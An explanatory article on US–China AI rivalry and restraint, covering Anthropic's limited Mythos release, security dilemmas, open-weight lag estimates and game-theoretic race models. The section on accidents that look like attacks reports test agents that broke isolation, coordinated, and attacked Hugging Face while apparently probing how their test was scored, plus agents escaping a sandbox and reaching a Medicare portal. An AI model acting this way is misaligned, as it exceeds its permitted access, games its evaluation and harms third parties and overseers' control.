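# AI competition and self-restraint: when states and AI developers hold back from actions their rivals fear

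## What restraint means between AI rivals

Restraint between rivals means choosing not to take an available action that the other side would see as threatening. The idea comes from the study of war and diplomacy. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, mainly to competition between the United States and China. Several American companies explicitly aim to build powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that other governments may fear for their survival if these companies succeed well before anyone else, and that some might attack to prevent this.

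### A model that its maker held back

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic had a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, and had to decide who should get it. Mythos was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison (2026) relayed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Knowing about such a flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker break in through it.

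Anthropic gave a small group access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme instead of releasing it to the public. According to Anthropic (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

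Many in the software industry saw this as caution, but officials in Beijing were less reassured. Unnamed sources in NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi* said the officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He was alarmed by what the models could do, though he did not allege that anyone had used either one against China, as Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

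Anthropic's decision against a general release of Mythos kept a dangerous tool from criminals and left it in the hands of American firms. A general release would have given access to China and to every hacker. Not building Mythos might have calmed Beijing more, but only if other developers had also held back, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. One Chinese commentary, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, called Anthropic's choice a high-stakes bet and said nobody yet knew whether it was right.

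### Three kinds of restraint

Anthropic's choice was restraint in deployment, which means that the owner of an existing system does not release it or put it into service. Armed forces face the same choice. In a 2019 policy brief, Imbrie and Kania warned that militaries might rush unsafe or untested AI systems into the field to gain an edge. A military that waits for test results before fielding a system is also showing restraint in deployment.

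Restraint can come as early as development, when a company or state pauses work on a system or never builds it. Proposals include not building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at all, and keeping several countries at a similar level of AI capability so that none gets far ahead.

The last kind of restraint is in the use of power, when a state has the capability and the lead but declines to exploit them. Patell and Guest use the word "restraint" only for this kind. They have in mind a United States whose AI would let it easily threaten its adversaries' survival, which they call "trampling", but which decides not to do so.

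The wider sense of restraint is useful because each kind gives a rival a different worry. If the system was never built, the rival need not guess what its owner intends, but must still know that no secret project exists. If the system sits in a company's data centre, the rival must also ask who can access it and when the policy might change. If the other side already holds overwhelming power, the rival's safety depends almost entirely on that side's future intentions.

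Patell and Guest argue that the motive for holding back is self-interest, even if it can look like a favour to an adversary. In their view, a war with a near-equal power would badly harm the United States even if it won, and the ability to trample others is not worth that risk. They point to moments in the Cold War when Washington shaped its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war.

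### How fear turns into conflict

The Mythos case is what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Finding flaws in American software protects Americans, but Chinese networks run on much of the same software, and anyone with a list of unrepaired flaws could use it to break into them.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives an older example. The United States worked on missile defence and left the treaty that limited it. Missile defence protects the country that builds it, but it also threatens to weaken an opponent's ability to strike back. Russian concern about this appears to have contributed to a new threat to Americans, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that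 steers itself across long distances and that missile defences cannot stop.

Suspicion over AI is mutual. In November 2026 a British agency said China was "highly likely" to use AI often in hacking operations by 2028. China's foreign ministry replied that Britain was smearing China without evidence, according to *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

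A state that fears attack can try deterrence, reassurance, or both together. Deterrence works through threats. If China believes that firing missiles at American data centres would bring American missiles in return, it has a reason not to fire. Reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not intend to harm it, so that it has less reason to attack. For instance, a state could let its rival's inspectors see what a data centre is doing.

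Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection, shows that deterrence by retaliation is limited because the defender must know who attacked. Nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but a saboteur who corrupts a model or a hacker who wrecks a training run might hope to stay hidden. Physical protection is also limited, because an attacker can pick whichever chip plant, power line or researcher the defender left exposed. Reassurance would help against both covert and open attacks if the rival believed it. A promise alone is weak evidence because an aggressive state could make the same one, so much of the literature turns to costly signals, which are harder to fake because they require a sacrifice.

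Rivals most fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all the others and keep that position. People who think AI could give a country such a lead imagine it coming from unstoppable cyberattacks, near-perfect missile defences, explosive economic growth, or propaganda that can transform a foreign society's beliefs.

Fearon doubts it, at least against states with nuclear weapons. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either to destroy all of its opponent's weapons in one strike or to stop nearly every warhead fired back. Destroying them all means finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse them. As an illustration, a strike that depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, would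 succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. Fearon goes further and argues that no leader could reliably estimate the odds. Perfect defence looks even harder to him, because an opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course, or smuggle bombs in. He cites North Korea, whose arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with its enemies'.

The argument does not cover countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Fearon also relies partly on his expectation that engineers will find clever ways to secure nuclear command systems against cyberattacks. That is a guess, because the AI systems they must defend against may by then outperform them. Still, those who claim that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence bear the burden of proof, and their claim remains speculative.

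Leaders might act on it anyway. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers believe it can do. A government that expects a rival to become too strong later may attack now. This preventive attack differs from a preemptive one, which aims to strike first when the enemy is about to attack. A preventive attack on AI could be a missile strike on a chip factory, a cyberattack, the theft of key components or the murder of a researcher.

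Uncertainty also makes it possible to reassure a rival. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to trample others. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival puts the chance of each at one half, given the ones before it. It then sees a one-in-eight chance of being trampled. If American conduct lowers its estimate of the third to one quarter, the overall chance falls to one in sixteen. That might make war look like the worse gamble, even though the rival still does not trust Washington.

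Experts differ widely on how likely such attacks are. Mueller himself thinks China might prefer to let the Americans go first, steal what it can and put the technology to better use. Beijing's reaction to Mythos fits this milder view so far. NDTV Profit's sources said Chinese officials were not preparing immediate action against American developers, but were studying responses, including sanctions and trade blacklists, in case Washington moved against Chinese companies.

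### Governments, militaries and companies

Three kinds of actor matter here. Governments decide whether to race, threaten or negotiate. Their armed forces and intelligence services would use AI systems and carry out most attacks on a rival's systems. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, largely determine which systems are available to use. American frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

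A foreign government has several reasons to treat an AI company's choices as a matter of state. The company may sell to the military, as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI do under Pentagon awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Its home government may also take control of a release. On 12 June 2026 a White House directive barred all foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company paused access for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported.

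Rivals may assume that an AI developer works closely with its government even when the ties between them are loose. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the achievement as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. Americans view Chinese firms in much the same way. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which they judged was done "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing called such accusations unfounded, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

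This limits what a company can achieve alone. Anthropic can choose and vet its customers, but it cannot promise how the American armed forces will behave. Conversely, Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt Washington's ability to control powerful AI built by a private laboratory. If Washington cannot control such AI, its pledges about how the AI will be used are less reliable.

### How far ahead the leaders are

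How frightening a lead looks depends partly on its size. The power gap is the difference in capability between the leading side and the side behind it. No publicly available statistic measures it directly for states. The nearest substitutes compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries.

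On 29 May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading model, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter rule that requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

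Epoch thinks these figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also omits models that lack enough public results, and leading companies sometimes withhold their strongest systems.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the most advanced closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older on 70 short tasks. It got as far as a model nearly seven months older in a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20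 hours.

AISI cautions that the simulated networks had no active defenders, that there were few longer tests, and that the results cover only hacking. It also cautions that the results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. This last caution matters most for the power gap, because a lag of months can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models improved sharply in that time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test that The Decoder reported. By 16 October 2026,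 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best of the open models. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

These estimates suggest a lead of months in the models that outsiders can test, which is far from a decisive advantage. They do not cover secret government projects, chip supply, or how quickly an army can put a model to use. Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead might compound if better AI speeds up the building of still better AI. Withholding models may also widen the lead. If American officials are right that Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American systems, then a model that only a chosen group can query is harder to copy. Restraint in deployment would then make the leader safer from misuse and leave its rival further behind.

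## How rivals judge each other's AI work

Estimates that one side leads by a few months compare models that outsiders can test. A government's analysts also use a rival's data centres, army contracts and speeches to judge what the rival can do, and then to guess what it intends. They can easily be wrong about either, but mistakes about intentions are harder to correct.

### What outsiders can see

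Released models give the best evidence because rivals can run their own tests on them, which they cannot do with withheld models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Chinese commentators had to rely on the company's own account, and few of them loudly doubted it, according to ChinaTalk. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for company founders, warned that once companies stop selling their best models, competitors will struggle even to learn how those models work. Without access to a rival's models, an analyst might mistake marketing for a breakthrough or miss an unannounced system.

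Data centres are too large and use too much electricity to hide easily, and their size gives a rough idea of the owner's computing power. But computing power is an imperfect guide to ability. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points out that DeepSeek had a limited number of chips, yet its R1 model outperformed several top American models with a fraction of the computing power. The paper adds that ten times the computing power brings much less than ten times the performance. An analyst who only counted chips would have underrated DeepSeek. The analyst also couldn't tell from a satellite picture whether the machines inside a data centre were being used for military planning or customer service.

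Army purchases are closer to military use. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers in the study reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, and many advertise technology for both civilian and military buyers. The count depends on what firms disclose about their owners, and it leaves out secret purchases, which have no public notice.

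A contract also shows what an army wants, which may be far from what its units can use. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics discussed their country's difficulties developing and fielding AI. An American analyst who read only the contracts would think the Chinese military was further along than its own experts did.

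### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Rivals may know what an AI system can do without knowing what its owner wants it for. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that the danger of this uncertainty depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether a rival can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

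Jervis expressed the first variable partly as the amount a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose two states only want to be safe but cannot tell each other's defensive forces from offensive ones, and one of them spends $100 million. If 50 cents offsets a dollar, the other responds with $50 million, the first replies with $25 million, and the spending dies down. If it takes two dollars to offset one, the responses grow to $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and the states end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

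The second variable is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones, which determines whether a rival responds to each purchase at all. If they look different, a peaceful state can buy only defensive forces, and its rival can relax. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

| | Rivals cannot tell offence from defence | Rivals can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage | The most dangerous case: states that only want safety arm as if they meant to attack | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor may still win |
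| Defence has the advantage | Suspicion remains, but states can often protect themselves without endangering others | The safest case: attack is hard and preparations for it give warning |

Rivals can't easily tell whether general-purpose AI is meant for attack or defense. Mythos needs no separate version for attack, because the software flaws it finds can be either repaired or exploited. Even an inspector with full access to the model would not learn which use its owner intended. That depends on what the owner does with the flaws, and a rival can see the repairs that software makers publish but not the flaws that someone keeps secret.

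It is less clear whether offence or defence has the advantage, and the answer may depend on who has access. In an analysis translated by ChinaTalk, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC looked at Anthropic's Project Glasswing. China's banks, power companies, government offices and hospitals use open-source software and operating systems in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing members could learn of the flaws and fix them quickly, but Chinese security firms had to find and repair them on their own, which left their customers exposed for longer. On this reading, Glasswing helped its members defend themselves but gave attackers an advantage against everyone else.

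One Chinese security researcher, who uses the pseudonym Wen'an, saw it differently. Wen'an told the outlet X.PIN that Mythos mattered mainly because it lowered the skill an attacker needs, and thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first. Early evidence also suggests that defenders are doing better than IDC's argument implies. Martin noted in September 2026 that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, while attacks had not risen in proportion. That covers only a few months, and a state that has broken into a network may remain there undetected. Still, nobody has shown that AI puts the world in Jervis's most dangerous case. Officials may fear that it does, and they have little evidence to correct that fear because offensive and defensive preparations are so hard to tell apart.

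### Companies mistaken for their governments

How well a rival can separate civilian from military AI also depends on the country that builds it. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, points to how far private companies must serve the state's aims and how closely civilian and military industry are linked. Where the obligation is strong and the links are close, a foreign observer has little reason to treat a civilian product as harmless.

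Kot uses this to explain American policy towards China since the 1990s. The US government approved sales of sensitive technology for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As Xi Jinping tied companies more closely to the armed forces, American officials lost faith in that distinction and moved to country-wide controls on advanced chips. Kot warns that the theory rests on a single case. That case also covers only how Chinese institutions affected American fears, not the reverse.

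Americans still disagree about how closely China's AI developers are tied to its military. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military.

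CSET's contract data do not fully support either view. They show that the Chinese military buys from many private firms, but not that every private firm serves the military. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites an analysis that DeepSeek has become part of the military's effort to modernise its health care. Even if that is right, software used in an army hospital is very different from software that guides missiles, though observers who already suspect DeepSeek will treat it as proof.

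Chinese observers make the same leap about American companies, and the evidence for this is more than anecdotal. AlphaGo, whose 2016 victory at Go impressed Chinese military researchers, came from a Google-owned company in London, and the game has no military use. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Wenquan Xiao measured AlphaGo's effect using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates an event's effect by how far the affected case later differs from a weighted mix of other cases that had tracked it before the event. AlphaGo led to a significant increase in military AI publications by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Xiao found. A closer reading of the texts also supported the link to American power.

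The size of AlphaGo's effect is somewhat uncertain because other American events around the same time had a similar effect. In late 2014 the US defence secretary had announced the "Third Offset", a strategy to preserve America's military edge through new technology. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2025 text analysis in International Affairs, describes how Chinese strategists read the reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China issued its own national AI plan in July 2017.

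*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety of them, about 64 per cent, mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. The most cited article was about AlphaGo. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, wrote elsewhere of AI in warfare, "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up".

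These articles show what a professional community thought, which may differ from what Chinese leaders believed. Most authors worked for military institutes, universities or defence companies, and people who write about military AI tend to favour it. A few dissented, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI because of vague hopes could damage the military's modernisation. An officer who wants a larger budget also has a reason to make the Americans look strong. But the articles were written in Chinese for Chinese colleagues, so their authors had little reason to feign anxiety for foreign readers.

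The reaction to Mythos ten years later was similar. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in a story carried by NDTV Profit that China's worry about Anthropic was part of a wider one. He said American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with their government or military.

Yet Anthropic was in open conflict with that government. It had insisted on extra safeguards for military use of its models, and officials had banned federal agencies from using its technology, a decision the company was fighting in court. Anyone in Beijing who took Anthropic for an arm of the Pentagon would have been badly wrong. But Beijing had other grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic shared Washington's view of China as a rival despite their dispute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Washington to keep high-end chips out of China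 and called the Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

### Which race is Beijing running?

Speeches and official plans are usually meant for several audiences, so they may reveal intentions less directly than they seem to. In August 2026 Donald Trump explained his caution about AI rules by saying he did not want America to "come in second to China". A White House spokeswoman spoke of innovation to "widen the gap between America and the rest of the world", NDTV Profit reported. Both may have been talking mainly to American voters and companies.

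In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing sees in the AI competition between the United States and China the ingredients of the security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950. These include mutual suspicion and the lack of any authority above the two states. From China, the American government's talk of "winning the AI race" and its trade restrictions look like an effort to contain the country and preserve American dominance.

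In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), a scholar at Peking University, thinks the term "security dilemma" is too mild. In Herz's version, both sides want only to keep what they have and frighten each other by accident, but Qi argues that China and the United States both hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. If so, some of the fear is justified, and clearing up misunderstandings would remove only part of it. Qi's admission that China wants this too is hard to dismiss as public relations, even though essays like his and Xiao Qian's are in English and presumably meant in part for Americans.

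Washington's greatest fear is that Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly another name for powerful AI, and would use it to dominate. The evidence for such a race is thin. The 2026 US threat assessment, as The Cipher Brief summarises it, describes a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, which China could do without being the first to build AGI. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese political economist, recommends a route of that kind in *China's AI Strategy*. He wants China to spread affordable open-source AI through the developing world with subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure, much as it once spread cheap manufactured goods. He speaks for himself, though his advice is consistent with the many open models that Chinese companies have released.

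Brundage and Werner suggest that a real race might begin if Chinese leaders came to see AI as a matter of the Party's survival. China could then push for a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts and build it much faster than the United States could. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner did not think Beijing saw AI that way yet. A project of that size would be hard to miss, and it would be better evidence of a race than a speech would be. But it would show China's effort and not its purpose, because a government might also want such a centre to run cheap AI services for a billion people.

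Chinese regulators take very powerful AI seriously. They have said in their safety framework since September 2024 that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power on its own, according to Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. In the 2025 version, they added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. Such beliefs could lead a government to hurry or to slow down, so the framework does not show whether Beijing is racing.

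Each side may be more afraid of falling behind than eager to pull ahead. *The US Factor* found Chinese military writers focused on catching up with the United States, while many American commentators thought China was already winning. Its material ends in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and Chinese ambitions may have grown since. The Cairo Review argues that believing the other side is ahead could matter more than whether it is, and that talk of an arms race is already creating one.

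A US House committee report called "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must" tied China's progress in AI to purchases and theft. Xiao Qian (2026), discussing the report in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, observed that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Beliefs in Beijing must shape Chinese policy in the same way.

Better information might not quickly reduce distrust between China and Western countries, because they also seem to differ about how trust develops. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that Western officials expect rules and transparency to build trust step by step, while Chinese officials tend to want trust before they accept such arrangements. If the United States asked to inspect a laboratory, China could suspect spying and refuse, which the United States could take as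 a sign of guilt. This is one scholar's generalisation about two large bureaucracies, so it should not carry much weight alone.

### When an accident looks like an attack

In the cases so far, the rival intended what the observer saw. But AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can do things that nobody ordered. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

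The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that examines AI models, investigated the episode in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The victim had thus announced the attack four days before OpenAI recognised it as its own. Hundreds of attackers working together would look to most investigators like a well-funded organisation, quite possibly a state. A rival would find even the true explanation suspicious, because OpenAI was measuring how well its AI could break into computers. Developers run such tests to learn what safeguards a model needs, but an army would run the same tests before using the model as a weapon. This is another case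 of Jervis's problem of telling offence from defence.

In another case that year, an OpenAI agent under test reached an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia is an American ally, so its officials could ask OpenAI and Washington what had happened and had some reason to believe the answer. If the same agent had reached a Chinese health system, officials in Beijing would have known that an American company's software was inside a government network and that the company called it a mistake. Both facts would have been consistent with either an accident or a disguised attack.

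Evidence that fits both explanations equally well leaves people believing what they believed before. Suppose that in calm times an official thinks one in ten such intrusions is deliberate. After learning that the traffic came from OpenAI's servers and OpenAI has apologised, the official should still think one in ten. In a crisis over Taiwan, the official might start at one in two and should stay there after learning the same facts. The risk that a stray agent starts a conflict therefore depends heavily on how bad relations already are.

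The software's nationality is no better a clue. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, or sealed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, as Realtid reported. If it had then damaged a British network, investigators would have found a Chinese model that a British agency had set running. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the July intrusion because more restricted American models were less useful. Suspected Russian spies used Anthropic's Claude against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026).

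Private individuals can also be mistaken for states. Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Martin relayed that two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A small Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of combat drones that could pick targets, including people, without a human decision. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the team not to be a Russian state entity. Anthropic could study the team's accounts and activity, but a foreign intelligence service that saw only the finished software might well have concluded that it had found a Russian army programme.

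In accidents, too, the developer usually holds the best evidence, and the government that feels attacked has to ask for it. Qi proposes that Washington and Beijing agree in advance on a short list of facts to share when an AI incident is unclear: when it happened, which sector it hit, how sure they are about who did it, whether someone may have faked the evidence, and what they have done to contain it. He would leave blame for later so that officials can first find out whether the danger is real and spreading. The proposal could help most in the first days, when even the responsible company may not know what its agents have done. But a state that had attacked on purpose could fill in the same list.

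## When competition rewards or punishes holding back

A government usually has to decide whether to race before it knows what its rival intends. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when restraint is the better choice. In the simplest case, two states each decide once whether to race to build powerful AI or hold back, and neither sees the other's decision first. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the state that is choosing.

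| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

### Two games that differ by one number

A state that is sure its rival will hold back should do the same, because it gets 4 rather than 3. A state that is sure its rival will race should race too, because it gets 2 rather than 0. If the state thinks the chances are even, holding back is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 2.5, so it races. The two choices are equally good when the chance that the rival holds back is two-thirds, and holding back is better only when the chance is higher.

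This game is a trust dilemma. Both states like mutual restraint best, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Each state then does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0), so even complete trust in the rival gives it no reason to hold back. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

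Whether a government faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on what it expects from winning the race. If it expects to control its AI safely and dominate with it, it will prefer being the only racer to mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It will prefer that nobody races, as in a trust dilemma, if it expects to lose control of the AI or to provoke a war by building it. The difference matters for diplomacy because proof that the rival has stopped is a reason to stop as well in a trust dilemma, but a chance to pull ahead in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma.

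Public arguments for racing often don't make clear which game the rivals are playing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral American moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited a plan announced by Alibaba's chief executive to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But holding back while the rival races is the worst result in both games, so the warning gives no reason to reject a moratorium that China also keeps.

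*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a formula to argue that AI competition between states is a prisoner's dilemma. In the formula, each state's security is its own AI capability minus the rival's capability, multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. If safety work slows a state down, any pause lowers its security, so both states cut safety to the minimum. The formula has no term for an AI disaster, so it can't show whether fear of one would stop the race.

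### Would the winner be better off?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. They argue that these beliefs make racing self-defeating.

A rival with the same beliefs might attack before the project is finished. If the project did succeed, its AI could overpower the armies of great powers, so losing control of it would put its owner in mortal danger. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast near the end, because otherwise rivals could keep up. Fast improvement would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled system would give enormous power at home to the company, project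 leader or security agency that ran it, and the United States might lose the liberal democracy it had raced to protect.

Their own example shows how a rational state could still race. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. Building is then the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would make holding back the smaller risk, even though China might still cheat.

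Katzke and Futerman therefore think that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect. They claim that a state needs less confidence in its rival as the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing grows. That is true if mutual restraint becomes more attractive and nothing else changes. Raising its value from 4 to 6 in the table above lowers the required chance that the rival will hold back from 67 to 40 per cent. But they also assume that a state considers being at a rival's mercy as bad as anything that could happen to it. If restraint alone is worth −10 instead of 0, with the other values as in the table, the required chance rises to 92 per cent, so a state can sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still race because it is a little unsure of its rival.

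The argument also works only on governments that believe in the dangers. Leaders who trust their engineers to keep control, and who expect no attack, would still see a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the familiar claim that "we" must build such AI because "they" will. Whether the claim holds depends on how severe and how likely the racers think a disaster would be.

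### How bad a disaster would have to be

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how much a government must fear a disaster before a moratorium serves its own interests. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching it first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. If a state that paused wins, it wins safely. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0.

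The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured against the value of a safe win. Their formulas give two thresholds for each state:

- It should pause if its rival pauses when C ≥ qW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.
- It should pause even if its rival races when C ≥ qsW(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The safety of racing, s, is 0.85. B, the boost a state gets from racing, equals 1 − s divided by the level of technological uncertainty.

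In an even race where the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1), the states race if both think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a win would be good. If they put the ratio between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The size of the lead changes this. The table compares an even race with one in which the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

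| Cost of a catastrophe | Even race | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause, and the leader needs no trust |
| 10 | Both pause without needing trust | Both pause, and the leader needs no trust |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard is also more tempted to race while the leader is being careful. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 2, the lead destroys a possible agreement, while at a loss of 5 it makes an agreement unnecessary. A government would have to know how much its rival fears a catastrophe to tell whether its own lead is helping.

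Pausing becomes easier when winning is worth less or uncertainty is greater. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds in an even race fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the advantage stays at 1 but uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

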